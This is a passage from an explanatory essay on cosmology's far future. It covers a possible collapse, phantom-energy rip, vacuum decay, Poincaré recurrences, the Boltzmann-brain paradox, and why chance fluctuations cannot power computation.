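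If the universe collapsed before distances doubled, heat death would never arrive. By the time of the collapse, the smallest stars would have lived through only a fraction of a per cent of their lives, and no stellar black hole would have begun to shrink. The sky would never fall to half its present temperature, so waiting would increase the number of bits each joule could erase by a factor of less than two, instead of 10³⁰. The 1.8 × 10⁶² joules in the supercluster estimates could erase about 10⁸⁵ bits into such a sky, compared with 2 × 10⁹³ at 10⁻⁸ K.

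Black holes would still be cold, and their capacity for entropy depends on their mass, not on the temperature of the sky. A civilization able to put its waste heat into one could therefore in principle do nearly as well as before, but it would have to finish within 20 billion years.

The figure of 33 billion years is one model's best fit. Luu and colleagues found a negative constant more likely than a positive one, but the data allow a wide range of values, and the result depends on the assumed shape of the field's energy. In this kind of model, the density of dark energy can never have risen. Abdul Karim and colleagues tested several models with that property and found they fit the data somewhat better than a constant density, but less well than the straight-line formula, in which the density did rise. So the evidence that makes people consider a collapse does not particularly favour this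 model of one. Schilling fairly describes a collapse as a remote possibility.

### If dark energy grows, or the vacuum decays

If w stays below −1, dark energy becomes denser as space expands. Robert Caldwell, Marc Kamionkowski and Nevin Weinberg showed in *Phantom Energy* (2003) that it would then overcome every force that holds things together, first in groups of galaxies and last in atoms. For constant w, the time left is about

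(2/3) × 1/[|1 + w| H₀ √(1 − Ω)],

where H₀ is today's expansion rate and Ω is matter's share of today's energy density. Camilleri and colleagues obtain w = −1.002 ± 0.017 if w never changes, though they warn that their data sets conflict under that assumption. Taking w two standard errors below the central value, at −1.036, gives about 320 billion years. The event horizon would shrink as the end approached, so its entropy would fall, and the argument that empty space is the state of greatest entropy would no longer apply.

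The survey data that favour changing dark energy fit a w that was below −1 in the past and is above −1 today. A single field of the usual kind cannot cross −1, which is one reason many theorists doubt the fit.

*Vacuum decay* could end any of these futures. The fields that fill space may be in a state of low energy that is not the lowest possible. If so, a small bubble of the lower state would eventually form somewhere by quantum tunnelling, grow at nearly the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. The measured masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark suggest that the fields are in such a state, unless undiscovered particles stabilise it. Anders Andreassen, William Frost and Matthew Schwartz calculated in 2018, with 95 per cent confidence, that it will last more than 10⁵⁸ years.

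For a civilization that sleeps for 10¹² years, the risk of vacuum decay would be below one in 10⁴⁵, but the risk matters for plans that take far longer. The scheme for radiating a supercluster's energy near the horizon temperature needs at least 10¹³⁰ years, and the vacuum might not last that long. The lower limit on the vacuum's lifetime is also shorter than the time black holes take to evaporate.

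### How long before an equilibrium repeats itself

Even if dark energy is constant, the vacuum is stable and our region of space reaches equilibrium, that equilibrium might not last. The molecules in a box of gas keep moving after the gas reaches equilibrium, and very rarely they all gather in one half of the box by chance. A closed system with a finite number of states must eventually return arbitrarily close to any state it has been in, which physicists call a *Poincaré recurrence*.

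In *Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant* (2002), Lisa Dyson, Matthew Kleban and Leonard Susskind applied this to de Sitter space. If the horizon's entropy counts real states, the region inside it is a finite system and must behave like the box. It spends a fraction e^(−ΔS/k) of its time in conditions whose entropy is ΔS below the maximum, so the typical wait for such conditions is proportional to e^(ΔS/k).

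Because an object of energy E lowers the horizon's entropy by E/T, the waits are as follows. It makes no visible difference whether one counts them in years or in seconds:

| What appears by chance | Fall in entropy | Typical wait in years |
|---|---|---|
| An electron and a positron | 5 × 10³⁹ k | 10^(2 × 10³⁹) |
| A human brain of 1.4 kilograms | 4 × 10⁶⁹ k | 10^(1.8 × 10⁶⁹) |
| A region like today's universe | 3 × 10¹²¹ k | 10^(1.4 × 10¹²¹) |
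| A region like the universe at 380,000 years | 3.3 × 10¹²² k | 10^(1.4 × 10¹²²) |

The brain's own entropy, about 4 × 10²⁶ k, is far too small to affect the result, which depends almost entirely on the energy needed to make the brain's matter.

### The paradox of the chance observer

The last two rows contain the paradox. The early universe had much less entropy than today's, so a fluctuation that produces today's universe directly, including old stars and fossils of animals that never lived, is vastly more common than one that produces a hot, smooth beginning. If history repeats forever, nearly everyone who sees a world like ours is in a universe that formed directly in that state. Dyson, Kleban and Susskind concluded that our universe would then be highly atypical, and that it may not have a true cosmological constant.

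Later writers extended the argument to a single brain with false memories, which requires a much smaller fluctuation than a planet or a galaxy does. Physicists call such a brain a *Boltzmann brain*, after Ludwig Boltzmann, who in the 1890s considered the idea that the universe is a fluctuation. By this reasoning, nearly all observers with our memories are Boltzmann brains and will dissolve at once.

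Nobody seriously believes this describes their own situation. A person who accepted it would have no reason to trust the astronomy that led to it, since their memories of telescopes would be false too. Most cosmologists therefore treat it as a sign that some assumption is wrong, though they disagree about which one.

James Hartle and Mark Srednicki (2007) rejected the assumption that people should expect to be typical of all observers. They argued that a theory isn't wrong merely because it predicts many other observers in different circumstances. Don Page (2006) accepted the assumption and estimated from it that the vacuum must decay within about 20 billion years. An expanding universe makes ever more space in which brains can form, so ordinary observers can outnumber those brains only if the vacuum decays faster than space grows.

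Page's conclusion depends on counting observers across the whole of expanding space. Within a single horizon, a vacuum that lasted 10⁵⁸ years, or even 10¹⁰⁰⁰, would decay long before the first Boltzmann brain appeared. String theorists have also argued that any de Sitter vacuum in their theory decays before its recurrence time. In either case, no recurrence would happen. No one has settled how to count observers in an infinite universe, so Page's prediction, which rests on one method of counting, deserves very little weight.

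### Whether empty space fluctuates at all

In *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations* (2014), Kimberly Boddy, Sean Carroll and Jason Pollack questioned an earlier step, whether anything happens in the vacuum that could produce a brain.

An electron in an undisturbed hydrogen atom illustrates their distinction. Quantum theory gives only probabilities for where a measurement would find the electron. The atom's quantum state stays the same from one moment to the next, although people often say that the electron's position fluctuates. The electron does not move around and eventually turn up somewhere unusual. One of the possible results occurs only when something interacts with the atom and keeps a record.

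The same applies to de Sitter space once it is empty. Any remaining particles cross the horizon, and the region settles into a state that does not change with time. A thermometer there would show the horizon temperature, but an empty region contains no thermometer or any other object that could record something. Boddy and colleagues conclude that no brains form, because nothing happens that could form them.

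The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is the many-worlds view of quantum theory, in which the quantum state never collapses. In rival theories where it collapses at random, matter could still appear in an empty region. The second is that disturbances can leave permanently, which requires the world to have an infinite number of quantum states. On the most literal reading of the horizon's entropy, the states inside one horizon are the only ones. Boddy and colleagues accept that in that case nothing can leave permanently and the recurrences return.

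Their reply is persuasive for de Sitter space as ordinary quantum field theory describes it. Whether that description holds in a theory of quantum gravity depends on what the horizon's entropy counts, which nobody has established. Anyone who relies on the entropy limit faces a slight difficulty, because the interpretation of this entropy that makes the limit on erasures most secure also allows the final equilibrium to break down.

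### Why chance cannot power a computer

If fluctuations do happen, they create negentropy from nothing, but a civilization could not use it, even with unlimited time to wait.

Suppose a machine repeatedly checks N bits that thermal motion flips at random, waiting until they are all 0. It then has N blank bits to use. This happens in a fraction p = 2⁻ᴺ of its checks, so the average gain is pN bits per check. But every check leaves a record, yes or no, which the machine must reset before the next check. When p is small, the record's entropy is about pN + 1.44p bits, so resetting the records uses slightly more blank bits than the machine collects. With N = 100, it would succeed about once in 10³⁰ checks, gaining 100 blank bits but using about 101 to reset the records.

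Larger fluctuations don't help, since the extra expenditure is there for every N. A device that reacts automatically and keeps no record, such as a spring-loaded trapdoor, fails because it is at the same temperature as everything else, so it opens at the wrong moments as often as at the right ones. Both schemes are versions of Maxwell's demon with a longer wait between useful fluctuations.

A large enough fluctuation could produce a working computer with fuel and blank memory. It would run until these were used up, and then the region would return to equilibrium. Over endless time there might be infinitely many such runs. But no earlier civilization could choose the program or supply the data, because the equilibrium in between would preserve no trace of it, and nobody would be there afterwards to read the answer.
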